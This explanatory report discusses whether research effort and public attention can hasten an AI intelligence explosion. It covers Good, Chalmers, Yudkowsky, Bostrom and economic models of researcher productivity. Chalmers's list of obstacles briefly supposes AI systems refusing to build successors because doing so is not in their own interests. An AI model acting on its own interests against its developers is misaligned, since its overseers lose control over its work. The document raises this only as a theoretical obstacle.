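# Can the singularity be hastened? Research effort, public attention and the intelligence explosion

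## What do "singularity", "intelligence explosion" and "hastening" mean?

An intelligence explosion is a large acceleration of progress in artificial intelligence (AI) caused by AI systems doing the work of improving AI. The statistician I. J. Good introduced the phrase in 1965. Futurists later began to speak of "the singularity", by which some mean Good's explosion and others a broader upheaval in technology and society. For decades the subject was discussed mostly in popular books, internet forums and small workshops, and Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, regretted that so few academics had looked at it. It has since drawn more academic attention. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), whose co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and senior staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, urges governments to prepare for one.

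If an intelligence explosion is possible, its date may depend on how many people work on AI, how much money they have, and how much the public cares. The main terms each have several meanings, which makes it hard to discuss whether people can hasten the explosion. "Singularity" is the most ambiguous. In *An overview of models of technological singularity*, Sandberg (2009) counted nine meanings in the literature.

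### Three uses of "singularity"

In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about the quickening pace of technology, which seemed to be nearing "some essential singularity in the history of the race". Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science-fiction writer, took up the word in the 1980s, and it has since acquired several meanings. Sandberg's nine meanings fall into three main groups: accelerating change, a prediction horizon, and the intelligence explosion. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, had drawn the same division in 2007 on the blog of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

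The inventor Ray Kurzweil uses "singularity" in the sense of accelerating change. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) argued that the rate of exponential growth in technology itself grows, because people use the tools of one stage to make those of the next and put more resources into a technology as it becomes more cost-effective. He estimated that the pace of progress doubles about every decade, and that the twenty-first century will see about 20,000 years of progress at the pace of its opening year. The singularity is then the part of the curve that looks vertical to an ordinary human being. In *The Six Epochs*, the first chapter of his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil wrote that growth rates nevertheless stay finite throughout.

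In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) instead used "singularity" to mean the creation of intelligence greater than human, because he thought our models of the world would stop working at that point. Besides AI, he listed large computer networks, close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain as routes to it. Vinge (2005) explained the choice of word in slides for a talk. Mathematicians use "singularity" for a place where some regular property fails, not necessarily one where anything becomes infinite, and physicists use it for a place where the rules change. Yudkowsky used chess to illustrate why our models would fail, since you have to play as well as the chess computer Deep Blue to know where it will move. Kurzweil, by contrast, thinks people can reason abstractly enough to make meaningful statements about life after the singularity.

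Good's sense is narrower and includes a mechanism, in which machines that are better than people at designing machines would design still better ones, and so on. Chalmers treats this as the core meaning of "singularity".

The three ideas support one another in their mild forms but, as Yudkowsky noticed, not in their strong forms. For example, someone who extends Moore's law (the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip) to 2099 assumes that prediction still works after smarter-than-human machines arrive, which contradicts Vinge's strong claim. They also assume that such machines don't change the pace of progress, which contradicts Good's.

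The choice of meaning also affects the question of hastening. On a strong reading of Kurzweil's curve, there is little to hasten, because rising investment is already part of why the curve bends upward. Good's explosion has a more definite trigger, a machine that can do AI research, so it makes sense to ask what would make that machine arrive sooner.

"Singularity" also has a mathematical sense, a point at which a modelled quantity goes to infinity in finite time. Chalmers quotes a sketch of one that Yudkowsky wrote in 1996. In it, computing speed doubles with every two years of design work, and the designers are machines running on the computers they design. The first doubling takes two calendar years. The designers then think twice as fast, so the next doublings take one year, six months, three months and so on. The sum 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … comes to 4, so speed in the model passes every finite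 level within four years. As Chalmers says, the laws of physics would stop real machines from reaching infinite speed, although they might become much faster before meeting those limits.

Very few people think infinite progress is plausible. Sandberg complained that the word "singularity" leads readers to assume a technological singularity must involve a mathematical one, and so to dismiss the subject as physically impossible. A model that goes to infinity can still be a decent description of the years before it breaks down.

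"Intelligence explosion" is also ambiguous, though less so. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, reserve the term for AI capabilities that go to infinity in finite time. Chan and colleagues use it for an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less. This report uses Chan and colleagues' definition because it is more useful for a question about dates and speeds, and calls the other a "mathematical singularity".

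### What goes into AI progress

Developers make a modern AI system by running a training program that adjusts a very large set of numbers until the system does well on the data they feed it. The system's quality depends on the algorithms (the methods of training and running it), the data, and compute (the available computing power). All three depend on people, who think up new methods, test them and decide which to keep.

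Developers need compute for the final training run, but they also use a large part of it for experiments and more for inference, which means running a finished system to do something useful. A laboratory with many good ideas but few chips would be slow to find out which ideas work.

Algorithmic progress is harder to observe than growth in hardware, so researchers measure it indirectly, by how little compute a given level of performance requires. Cunningham and colleagues use a simple version of this measure. They estimate how much training compute newer methods need to match the prediction error of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Between 2019 and 2026, that requirement fell by a factor of about 700, or roughly 2.5 per year. The measure is crude, and they note that a fuller account would consider what the systems can do and how the gains depend on scale.

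Their basic model joins these inputs in a loop:

- People, with some help from AI systems, find better algorithms.
- Better algorithms, together with compute for training, give more capable AI systems.
- More capable systems are more help in finding the next algorithms.

In a slower feedback loop, useful AI earns money that pays for more chips and data. A shortage of any input can weaken the loop. More researchers are therefore only one of several things that could speed up AI, and how much they help depends partly on whether the other inputs grow too.

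#### Software and hardware

Chan and colleagues sort improvements into hardware and software. Hardware improvements increase the quality or quantity of computing equipment. Software improvements include advances in algorithms and code, but also better data, training environments and management of research. Roughly, software covers everything that gets more out of the chips a developer already has.

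Software can feed back faster than hardware because developers can copy a better AI system onto existing machines and put it to work on research almost at once. A better chip design has no effect until someone manufactures the chips, and a large increase in supply may need new factories, which take years to build. For this reason, Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* divides hardware into chip technology, which is the research and design done at firms such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, and chip production, which is the physical making of chips. Of the three loops, the software loop has the shortest delays and the chip production loop has the longest.

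A software intelligence explosion is one in which better algorithms, data and methods are enough to drive the acceleration while the stock of hardware stays roughly fixed. Most of the recent argument is about this version because it could be the quickest. If better software alone were not enough, an explosion might still come from AI that also improved chips, but the time needed to produce those chips would slow it down. Software progress also has delays. A frontier training run can take three months or more, so "almost at once" applies only to putting a finished system to work.

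### How much "recursive self-improvement" covers

The loop is usually called recursive self-improvement (RSI), but people use the term for feedback of very different strengths. A short note from METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, surveys these uses. Everybody agrees that the term refers to feedback from the capabilities of AI models to the improvement of AI models. Some people, including the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy and Elon Musk, count any such feedback. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert uses the term only for feedback strong enough to make growth super-exponential, meaning that the growth rate itself keeps rising. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic use it only for full autonomy, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor without people.

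According to Cunningham (2026), in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Clark later distinguished a "maximalist" kind, the autonomous successor, from a "prosaic" kind, in which AI gives a compounding boost to the productivity of the laboratories. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, surveyed 1,250 papers and complained that the same vocabulary is used for quite different ambitions, from a system that revises its own answer to one that carries out AI research.

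Two people can look at the same laboratory and disagree about whether recursive self-improvement has begun because they define it differently. An engineer who uses an AI system to write code for the next one is already taking part in it under the weakest definition, but under the strongest it has not begun yet.

Cunningham and colleagues dropped RSI as a technical term and defined the steps separately. "R&D automatability" means that AI can autonomously make technological improvements at least equal to those of human researchers, at the same cost. "Self-sustaining acceleration" means that progress keeps speeding up even when outside inputs, such as human labour and training compute, stop growing. The first doesn't guarantee the second, because even if AI replaced every researcher in the field, progress could still slow down if each discovery were sufficiently harder to make than the last.

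Under the weak definition of recursive self-improvement, AI systems help to build better AI systems, whether or not progress accelerates as a result. This definition is convenient for a question about hastening because it doesn't assume the acceleration, which is disputed.

### What counts as hastening

To hasten an event is to make it happen earlier than it otherwise would have. Claims of hastening are easy to make but hard to check, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the supposed cause. Suppose a government doubles its spending on AI and a breakthrough follows two years later. From that timing alone, we can't tell whether the spending brought the breakthrough forward by ten years, by a month because another group was about to find the same thing, or not at all.

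For an intelligence explosion, the comparison covers the time before AI systems can take over AI research and the time after. Human effort may shorten the first period. In the second, AI systems do most of the research, and the pace depends largely on the strength of the feedback. Chalmers's version of Good's argument separates the same two periods. His first premise is that human-level AI will arrive "before long", which he stipulates as within centuries, and his later premises have greater intelligence following "soon after", within decades. Either timing claim could be right even if the other is wrong. Vinge's terms "soft takeoff" and "hard takeoff" apply only to the second period. A soft takeoff lasts years, and a hard one perhaps less than 100 hours.

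An example with invented dates shows what it means to move one part and not the other.

| | AI can take over AI research | Length of the machine-driven stage | AI is far beyond human level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without extra effort | 2040 | 2 years | 2042 |
| With extra effort | 2037 | 2 years | 2039 |

The extra effort has hastened the explosion by three years without making it steeper. A graph of AI capability from the takeover onwards would have the same shape in both rows, shifted by three years. Stronger feedback could instead make the explosion steeper without starting it sooner. If the takeover still came in 2040 but the machine-driven stage took one year instead of two, the endpoint would move only from 2042 to 2041, but people would have half as long to respond once the process was under way.

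A recent mathematical model gives some support for treating faster progress and an intelligence explosion separately. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) adapts the reproduction number from epidemiology, which here is above 1 when each improvement leads to further improvements that add up to more than the original. In the simplest form of the model, raising the baseline productivity of research speeds up progress without changing whether that number is above or below 1. Rapid progress is therefore poor evidence of an explosion. A system can also pass the threshold before anyone sees an acceleration.

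The two stages would be less sharply divided than the table shows. According to Chan and colleagues, AI systems already write most of the code at the companies that build them, so AI is more likely to take over the work gradually than on a single date. Starting the second stage earlier could also make it longer. If the world's stock of chips was still growing, automated researchers that arrived in 2037 would have fewer chips to run on than those that arrived in 2040, and a slower second stage could use up part of the three years gained.

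## What did I. J. Good argue, and does his argument go through?

Alan Turing, who had worked with Good on early computers, suggested in 1951 that thinking machines would not take long "to outstrip our feeble powers". *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) lists this remark among the early arguments about AI. Good added a mechanism, in which machines take over the design of machines. He described it in 1959 and again in 1965, and the differences between the two versions matter for whether the singularity can be hastened.

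### The versions of 1959 and 1965

Good (1959) gave the earlier version of his argument at the end of *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, a lecture on perceptrons, simple artificial neural networks that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt had devised. Good wrote that once somebody has designed a good enough machine, at a cost of perhaps $100 million, people can set it to work designing a better one. He wrote that an "explosion" will clearly occur at that point, and machines will take over all the problems of science and technology. He thought this could lead to a utopia or to the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing would be to give the machines the aim of serving human beings.

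Good guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years to develop, multiplied or divided by 1½, or about 13 to 30 years. The guess assumed that somebody would succeed within a century, which he thought more likely than not. He thought an artificial brain would probably be of little use until it was near some "critical size", so there would be only a very short period between having no very good machine and having a great many excellent ones. He therefore valued research on simulating intelligence with ordinary computers, which he thought would lengthen the transition and give people a chance to adapt.

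Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, gave the argument in the form that later writers quote. In his own order, it runs:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".
2. Designing machines is one of these intellectual activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
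4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

Good's argument describes what would happen if someone built an ultraintelligent machine, so he needed separate grounds for thinking that anyone would. Chalmers notes that Good expected one by 2000.

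Good opened the paper with a strong case for hastening: "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." If he was right, every year of delay is dangerous.

However, the five steps don't support the opening sentence. They concern what follows once the machine exists, so someone could accept all of them and still think that humanity would survive without it. The proviso also counts against haste, because a machine that arrived before anyone knew how to make it docile might threaten human survival. Good had named extermination as a possible outcome six years earlier.

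In 1959 Good wanted a long transition, and in 1965 he wanted the machine built early. These wishes are compatible, because the first is about how steep the rise is and the second is about when it starts. But they could conflict in practice. If researchers found a sudden shortcut to his "critical size", the machine would arrive early and people would have less time to adapt to it.

### Where the argument has a gap

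Steps 1 to 3 are fairly secure. A machine that beats every person at every intellectual activity also beats every person at designing machines. Chalmers explains why it could also design something better than *itself*, which isn't quite obvious. The machine can design something more intelligent than the best machine people can design, so if people designed it, it can design something more intelligent than itself.

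Even this is open to doubt, because Good compared the machine with any one person, whereas large teams design modern computers. A machine could design better than any member of a team but worse than the whole team. I don't think this is fatal to his argument, since the machine's owners could presumably run many copies of it, but one ultraintelligent machine might not be enough.

The serious gap is between steps 3 and 4. Even if each machine can design a better one, the improvements may not stay large, come quickly or continue for long. Chalmers gives an example in which a 10 per cent increase in intelligence leads to a 5 per cent increase in the next generation, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. The table compares this with a sequence in which every generation gains 10 per cent. Both start from a level of 100.

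| Generation | Every gain is 10 per cent | Each gain is half the last |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 110 | 110 |
| 2 | 121 | 115.5 |
| 3 | 133.1 | 118.4 |
| 5 | 161.1 | 120.6 |
| 10 | 259.4 | 121.3 |
| 50 | 11,739 | 121.4 |

Every machine in both columns designs a better machine, so both satisfy step 3. With constant gains, intelligence passes 100 times its starting level at the forty-ninth generation, but with halving gains it never reaches 1.22 times the starting level. The first improvement is the same in both columns, so you couldn't tell which sequence you were in by watching a machine design one better successor.

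The table also leaves out time. Suppose the gains stay at 10 per cent, but the first generation takes a year to design and each later one takes twice as long as the last. Ten generations would then take 1,023 years and make the machines about 2.6 times as intelligent, which is too slow to count as an explosion.

But shrinking gains don't rule out an explosion. If the first generation were eleven times as intelligent as its designers (a gain of 1,000 per cent) and the gains halved from there, the sequence would also converge, but to nearly 1,500 times the starting level. In *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*, Loosemore (2011) counts a rise to 100 to 1,000 times human intelligence as an explosion, and argues that Good never claimed improvement would continue without limit. On that reading, the important question is how far intelligence rises before the gains run out.

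Loosemore also argues that an explosion can't start until a machine is smart enough to understand its own design and skilled enough to work in an AI laboratory. A machine that could do all the housework might count as generally intelligent, but research would still go at the speed of human thought. Loosemore's requirement is weaker than Good's 1965 definition, because a machine could be a first-rate AI researcher without far surpassing everyone at everything. It is closer to Good's 1959 version, in which the machine only had to be good enough at design.

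### Chalmers's premises

Chalmers rebuilt the argument so that each doubtful step is a premise of its own. He uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. Every step of the argument holds only "absent defeaters". With that exception understood, it runs:

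1. People will build AI before long.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will soon follow.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will soon follow.
4. So AI++ will arrive before too long.

A "defeater" is anything that stops intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create intelligent systems. A nuclear war would be one, and so would a ban on the research. Chalmers doesn't define a defeater as anything that prevents a singularity, because his conclusion would then be nearly empty.

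For the first premise, he argues that the brain is a machine, which people should eventually be able to emulate. He also argues that if evolution produced human intelligence without any foresight, human designers should be able to do it much faster. In 2010 he thought AI was more likely than not to arrive before 2100, but said he would be surprised to see it within three decades. He thought the main bottleneck was finding the right algorithms, and he saw the field's long record of failed predictions as a reason for caution.

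The second premise depends on how people produce the first AI. Chalmers calls a method "extendible" if people can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. Sexual reproduction creates human-level intelligence but isn't extendible, because doing it better doesn't produce more intelligent children. Brain emulation isn't obviously extendible either, since a more accurate copy of a brain is no more intelligent than the original. Machine learning, in which a system learns from data, probably is extendible, because researchers can improve the learning algorithm or let it run for longer. Chalmers thinks that even an AI produced by a non-extendible method would probably help people find an extendible one.

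The gap in Good's argument is in the third premise. To fill it, Chalmers needs what he calls a proportionality thesis, the claim that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. This is enough to rule out the shrinking gains in the right-hand column of the table. The thesis only has to hold within some type of system that people can build, and for enough generations to reach superintelligence.

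#### Doing without a scale of intelligence

A percentage gain in intelligence makes sense only relative to a scale. Chalmers concedes that if the argument works on one scale, it will almost certainly fail on another, such as a logarithmic one. He therefore limits himself to scales that match our intuitive judgements, and then shows how to make the argument without the word "intelligence".

Take programming ability instead. Let G be a system's own programming ability, and let G′ be the programming ability of the best programmer it could create. Chalmers needs two conditions:

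- People can create a system with a higher G than their own.
- Among people and the systems that descend from their work, a system with δ times the G of another has at least δ times its G′.

Suppose people create a system with 1.1 times their programming ability. By the second condition, it can create a programmer at least 1.1 times as good as the best that people can create, and so at least 1.1 times as good as itself. The same reasoning applies to its successor, so after n generations programming ability is at least 1.1ⁿ times the human level.

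This version also makes clear that an explosion in one ability needn't spread to others. People mostly care about programming ability because they expect other abilities, such as doing science, to come with it. Chalmers calls it a substantive question which ones would. A better programmer might not be wiser or happier, for example, although it might be better at creating systems that are.

It also follows that a system far behind people overall could in principle start the process, if it was good enough at improving itself or designing successors. Chalmers thought it far from obvious that any such system would exist.

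#### What could stop it

Chalmers sorts the ways in which the argument could fail into structural, correlation and manifestation obstacles.

Structural obstacles would prevent any ability from amplifying itself. Humans might already be near the upper limit of intelligence, they might be unable to build anything cleverer than themselves, or successive gains might shrink. Chalmers thinks the last is the most serious. He argues that evolution is unlikely to have stopped just short of a limit, but he has less to say against shrinking gains. There he relies on how much difference small advantages in human talent seem to make, an argument that the philosopher David Thorstad has since attacked. Chalmers adds that a large increase in speed could partly make up for the smaller gains.

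With a correlation obstacle, the ability that explodes is one that nobody much cares about. With a manifestation obstacle, the capacity to build better systems exists but isn't used, either because something such as a disaster or a shortage of resources prevents it or because those who have the capacity don't want to use it. AI+ systems could also refuse to create successors, for instance because they saw successors weren't in their interests.

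Chalmers thought motivation was the most likely obstacle to an explosion. This matters for hastening because public attention can change motivation in either direction. When he discussed this with cadets and staff at West Point, they agreed that the American government probably wouldn't block the research, since that would only make it more likely that a foreign power got there first.

Chalmers's version of the argument is logically tidier than Good's, and an opponent has to choose which premise to reject. But its proportionality thesis is still an empirical claim. Chalmers says there is "some plausibility" in it, at least on an intuitive measure of intelligence, but he doesn't estimate how large the returns to better design would be.

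### Yudkowsky on returns to cognitive reinvestment

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, treats that estimate as the central problem. An AI system can use its thinking to get more computing power, faster computers or better algorithms, which let it think more and better. He calls the gain from this the return on cognitive reinvestment, and asks how large it is and whether it lasts.

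To explain the question, he describes the first man-made self-sustaining nuclear reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. Whether the reaction grew depended on whether k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron led to, was above 1. If k was below 1, the reaction died away. At the end of the experiment k was 1.0006, and the reaction doubled every two minutes.

The speed of the reaction depended as much on delay as on the value of k. About 0.6 per cent of the neutrons came late, from the breakdown of short-lived fission products. If k had been 1.0006 from the immediate neutrons alone, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second. The example shows why even a very good estimate of the returns wouldn't settle how fast an explosion would be, though Yudkowsky says he isn't arguing that AI would behave like uranium.

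He then sketches three possible futures for AI, according to the size of k.

In the "intelligence fizzle", k is below 1. For many problems in computer science, computing power must grow exponentially for performance to improve linearly. If an amount of cognitive work w returns only log(w), reinvesting that return gives log(w + log(w)). With w at 1,000 and natural logarithms, the successive returns are 6.908, 6.915 and 6.915, so the machine has more or less finished improving after one round.

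In the "intelligence combustion", k is slightly above 1. The world economy already works like this, since people reinvest the proceeds of discovery and growth has been roughly exponential. AI would gradually do more of the work, and growth would speed up, perhaps until the economy took between a month and a year to double. Yudkowsky thinks this is roughly the view of the economist Robin Hanson. He uses "intelligence explosion" only for the next case, but if the economy doubled every month, AI would probably also be compressing years of progress into months.

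In the "intelligence explosion" proper, k is well above 1 and the delays are short. All human progress has come from essentially the same brains, because people have never been able to use their discoveries to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons. An AI system could do the equivalent by rewriting its software or taking over more computers, without waiting for anyone to build a chip factory.

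The historical evidence doesn't pick out one of these. Yudkowsky lists cases that seem to point in different directions:

- Giving a fixed chess program exponentially more computing power produces only a linear rise in how far ahead it searches, and apparently in its rating.
- Better chess algorithms have done much more. Deep Blue had a rating of about 2,700 on 11.8 billion operations per second, while the later program Deep Rybka 3 had 3,202 on 2.4 billion.
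- Human ancestors did not need ten times as long to evolve from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*.
- The number of scientific papers doubles about every 27 years, yet it is doubtful that the world changed more between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970.

Yudkowsky argues that all the observations on this list are true together, so a good theory should explain every one of them, rather than pick one and assume AI will behave the same way. He wants what economists call microfoundations, a model of the underlying causes. For chess, that would mean modelling how a program improves with computing power and with the hours engineers spend on its algorithms, not just plotting ratings over time.

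Yudkowsky uses Moore's law to show what difference this makes. Kurzweil had drawn a graph in which computing power kept doubling at its usual pace even after computers were a billion times as powerful as a brain. Yudkowsky objected that engineers cause the doubling, so engineers who work much faster ought to produce it sooner. A critic could reply that anyone can count transistors, but nobody can observe the "difficulty" of making better chips. I think Yudkowsky is right that the old trend is a poor guide once the engineers themselves change. The critic is also right that a theory about unobserved difficulty can fit almost any prediction unless someone finds a way to measure that difficulty.

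Yudkowsky deliberately leaves out Chalmers's defeaters, such as governments stopping the process. He asks how fast a rational agent could improve if it were trying to improve as fast as possible. He also gives the date of an intelligence explosion as an example of something we probably can't know. So his paper is about how steep an explosion would be, and it offers little help with whether one can be hastened. It has no measured return curve and presents the problem as open.

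### Bostrom's optimization power and recalcitrance

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the problem a simple form in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a reading guide to the relevant chapter, his equation is:

Rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into making the system more intelligent, and recalcitrance is how hard it is to do that. Bostrom called the takeoff from human-level machines to superintelligence slow if it lasted decades or centuries, moderate if it lasted months or years, and fast if it lasted minutes to days.

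The equation shows what has to happen for growth to accelerate. Suppose the machine does all the work of improving itself, and that the effort it supplies is proportional to its intelligence. The result then depends on recalcitrance:

- If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially.
- If recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, the two effects cancel and intelligence grows in a straight line.
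- If recalcitrance rises faster than that, growth slows down, although it needn't stop.
- If recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises, growth is faster than exponential. If it falls in inverse proportion, the model reaches infinity in finite time, which makes it a mathematical singularity.

So even if each discovery is harder than the last, that counts against an intelligence explosion only if difficulty rises faster than the effort available to overcome it. Economists later made a similar comparison using a quantity called r, which they try to estimate from data.

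Bostrom's equation is also useful for thinking about hastening, because optimization power can come from people as well as from the machine. In an example with invented numbers, people supply 10 units of effort a year. The machine starts at intelligence level 1 and each year supplies as many units as its level. Every 10 units of effort raise that level by 1.

| Human effort per year | Time from level 1 to 100 | Time from level 100 to 1,000 |
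|---|---|---|
| 10 units | 23.0 years | 22.2 years |
| 20 units | 17.4 years | 21.4 years |

Doubling the human effort saves 5.6 years in the first stage, when people do much of the work, but less than a year in the second. After that, the growth rate depends almost entirely on recalcitrance and on how much work the machine can do. In this model, people can bring the rise forward a good deal without making it much steeper. But the example assumes that recalcitrance is constant and that twice as much human effort is twice as useful.

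The equation's obvious weakness is that it fits any rate of progress. If progress turns out to be slow, for example, we can say that recalcitrance was high. Bostrom didn't define intelligence in a way that lets anyone measure its rate of change, so the equation can't predict anything until someone finds a measure and estimates recalcitrance separately.

Bostrom gave reasons for thinking recalcitrance might be low around the human level. For example, a new system might be able to read the whole internet very quickly, or its owners might be able to buy it far more hardware. In the discussion of *Superintelligence 6*, one reader objected that developers would probably have used up these advantages on the way to human-level AI, and that each would help only once anyway. This objection looks stronger now, since developers already train their systems on much of the internet and spend enormous sums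 on chips.

The same reader thought the case for a fast takeoff must therefore rest on a huge increase in optimization power. People would become interested in a promising project and make it grow, until the system was doing most of the work of improving itself. The reader accepted that interest would bring more effort, but pointed out that effort on many projects increases all the time without any of them coming to rival the rest of the world. Bostrom hadn't said how much effort would be needed before the machine could take over, or how much faster progress would be if more people joined in.

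## How much faster does a field move with more researchers?

The economist Charles Jones devised an equation that answers this question. Earlier theories of economic growth predicted that a country with more researchers would grow faster for as long as it had them. In *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, Jones (1995) argued that the industrialised economies contradicted this prediction, because they had hired many more researchers over the decades while their growth rates had stayed much the same. In his equation, extra researchers speed up progress, but with two kinds of diminishing returns.

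### The Jones equation

In the notation of Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the equation is:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

The rate of change of the level of technology, A, equals a constant δ (delta) for the productivity of a researcher, times the number of researchers L to the power λ (lambda), times A to the power 1 − β (beta). For AI software, a doubling of A could mean that developers need half as much compute for the same capability.

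Lambda (λ) measures how much of the extra work is useful when more people work at the same time. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, they make progress only about 1.4 times as fast (2^0.5). The usual reason for a λ below 1 is duplicated effort, which economists call "stepping on toes". For example, when several firms race for the same patent, each pays for its own research programme, but the world gets only one invention.

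Duplication probably gets worse as a field grows. Suppose that each team working on a problem has a one-in-ten chance of solving it this year, whatever the others do. One team then has a 10 per cent chance, and two teams have a combined chance of 19 per cent, nearly double. But ten teams have a 65 per cent chance and twenty have 88 per cent, so the second ten raise the chance by only about a third. λ is about 0.93 for the first doubling and 0.43 for the later one. A constant λ is therefore a simplification, and some economists go further and set a limit on what parallel work can achieve.

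Beta measures how much harder it gets to find new ideas as the easy ones run out, which economists call "fishing out". It's easier to see what β does after dividing both sides of the equation by A, which gives the percentage rate of growth:

Growth rate of A = δ × L^λ ÷ A^β

If β is 0, a fixed number of researchers improves the technology by the same percentage every year. If β is 1, the percentage they add each year halves whenever A doubles. Ord points out that for any β above 0, a fixed number of researchers can't sustain even exponential growth. To keep the growth rate steady, L^λ has to rise as fast as A^β.

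This explains Jones's puzzle. If the number of researchers grows at a steady rate n, the growth rate of A settles at λn/β. So long-run growth depends on how fast the number of researchers grows, not on how large it is. If a country doubles its researchers once and then lets their number grow as before, its progress speeds up temporarily. It ends up with better technology than it would otherwise have had, but the same growth rate.

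In the equation, having more researchers also has a different effect from having faster ones. Chan and colleagues write that AI progress would probably slow dramatically if today's researchers were ten times fewer or ten times slower. With λ at 0.5, a tenfold cut in numbers would slow progress by a factor of about 3.2, because fewer researchers would duplicate less of each other's work. If everyone instead worked ten times slower, duplication would not fall, and progress would slow by the full factor of ten. Likewise, making researchers ten times faster would speed up progress more than having ten times as many.

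### How much sooner does a field reach a fixed target?

Suppose a constant number of researchers would take 20 years to reach some target in AI, such as systems that can take over AI research. How much sooner would the field reach it if the number of researchers doubled today and stayed doubled?

Rearranging the equation puts everything about the technology on one side and everything about time on the other:

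A^(β − 1) dA = δ × L^λ dt

Adding up the left-hand side from today's A to the target gives the fixed amount of research needed to get there. If L is constant, the right-hand side adds up to δ × L^λ × T, where T is the time to the target. Doubling L therefore divides T by 2^λ. For example, 20 years become 10 if λ is 1, and about 14.1 if λ is 0.5.

The speedup doesn't depend on β, even though β is the reason that progress gets harder. The larger field has to find the same ideas as the smaller one, and those ideas are equally hard for both. Beta affects the length of the original wait, and λ determines what fraction of it the extra people can remove.

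The assumption that the field would otherwise stay the same size makes a large difference. Suppose instead that the number of researchers already grows by 20 per cent a year, compounded continuously, and that the field would reach its target in 20 years on that path. A one-off doubling today now multiplies L by two at every later date. With λ at 0.5, the new waiting time T′ comes from:

√2 × (e^(0.1T′) − 1) = e² − 1

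The doubling shortens the wait to about 17.1 years, a saving of 2.9 years, compared with 5.9 in a field of constant size. The table gives results for other values of λ and for a doubling that lasts only five years. In every case, the wait would be 20 years without the extra researchers.

| | λ = 1 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant field, doubled permanently | 10.0 years | 14.1 years | 16.8 years |
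| Constant field, doubled for five years | 15.0 years | 17.9 years | 19.1 years |
| Field growing at 20 per cent, doubled once | 16.6 years | 17.1 years | 17.9 years |

In the growing field, λ hardly affects how much time is saved by doubling the number of researchers. A field that grows at 20 per cent a year doubles every three and a half years anyway, so doubling it today gives it the workforce it would have had three and a half years later. The doubling can't save more time than that, whatever the value of λ. Adding the same proportion of researchers therefore tends to save less time in a field that is already growing quickly.

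In the constant field with λ at 0.5, one per cent more researchers would bring the target forward by about five weeks, compared with about 16 days in the growing field. For a field of 10,000 people, one per cent is 100 people, so each would bring the target forward by about nine hours in the constant case. That is a large effect for one person's career to have on a world event, if the event really is on the path that the model assumes.

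#### What the calculation leaves out

New researchers have to be trained. If that takes five years, a constant field with λ at 0.5 reaches its target after 15.6 years instead of 14.1, and later still if experienced researchers have to stop work to teach the new ones. Other delays, such as the months that a large training run takes, don't depend on how many researchers there are.

The calculation also assumes that newcomers are as productive as existing researchers, but the most talented and enthusiastic people may well have joined already. If the newcomers are half as productive, doubling the headcount is like adding 50 per cent more researchers of the existing standard, and the 14.1 years become 16.3.

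The speedup also depends on where the new researchers come from. Someone who moves into AI from chip design may slow progress on the hardware that AI depends on, which would make the net speedup smaller than it looks. Someone who moves from medicine leaves useful work undone, which is a loss even though it doesn't affect the date of the singularity. And if the supply of compute doesn't grow with the field, some of the newcomers will have to wait for chips.

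### What happened when other fields added researchers

The best-known evidence that ideas get harder to find comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020), which defines research productivity as the growth rate of a technology divided by the effective number of researchers. If a field grows at 5 per cent a year with 100 researchers and still grows at 5 per cent with 200, its research productivity has halved.

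An economy-wide comparison could be misleading. A growing economy makes more kinds of product, so the number of researchers per product might not have risen. Bloom and colleagues therefore also looked at particular products, crops, diseases and firms.

#### Chips

For chips, the technology is the density of transistors, which has doubled about every two years since the early 1970s. To count the researchers, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2019, *Online Appendix to “Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?”*) collected the research budgets of more than 35 multinational companies and used each company's patents to estimate how much of its budget went on semiconductors. They then divided total semiconductor spending by the wage of highly skilled workers to get the number of researchers that money could hire.

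By this measure, keeping up the usual doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The growth rate was about the same, so research productivity had fallen by a factor of about 18.

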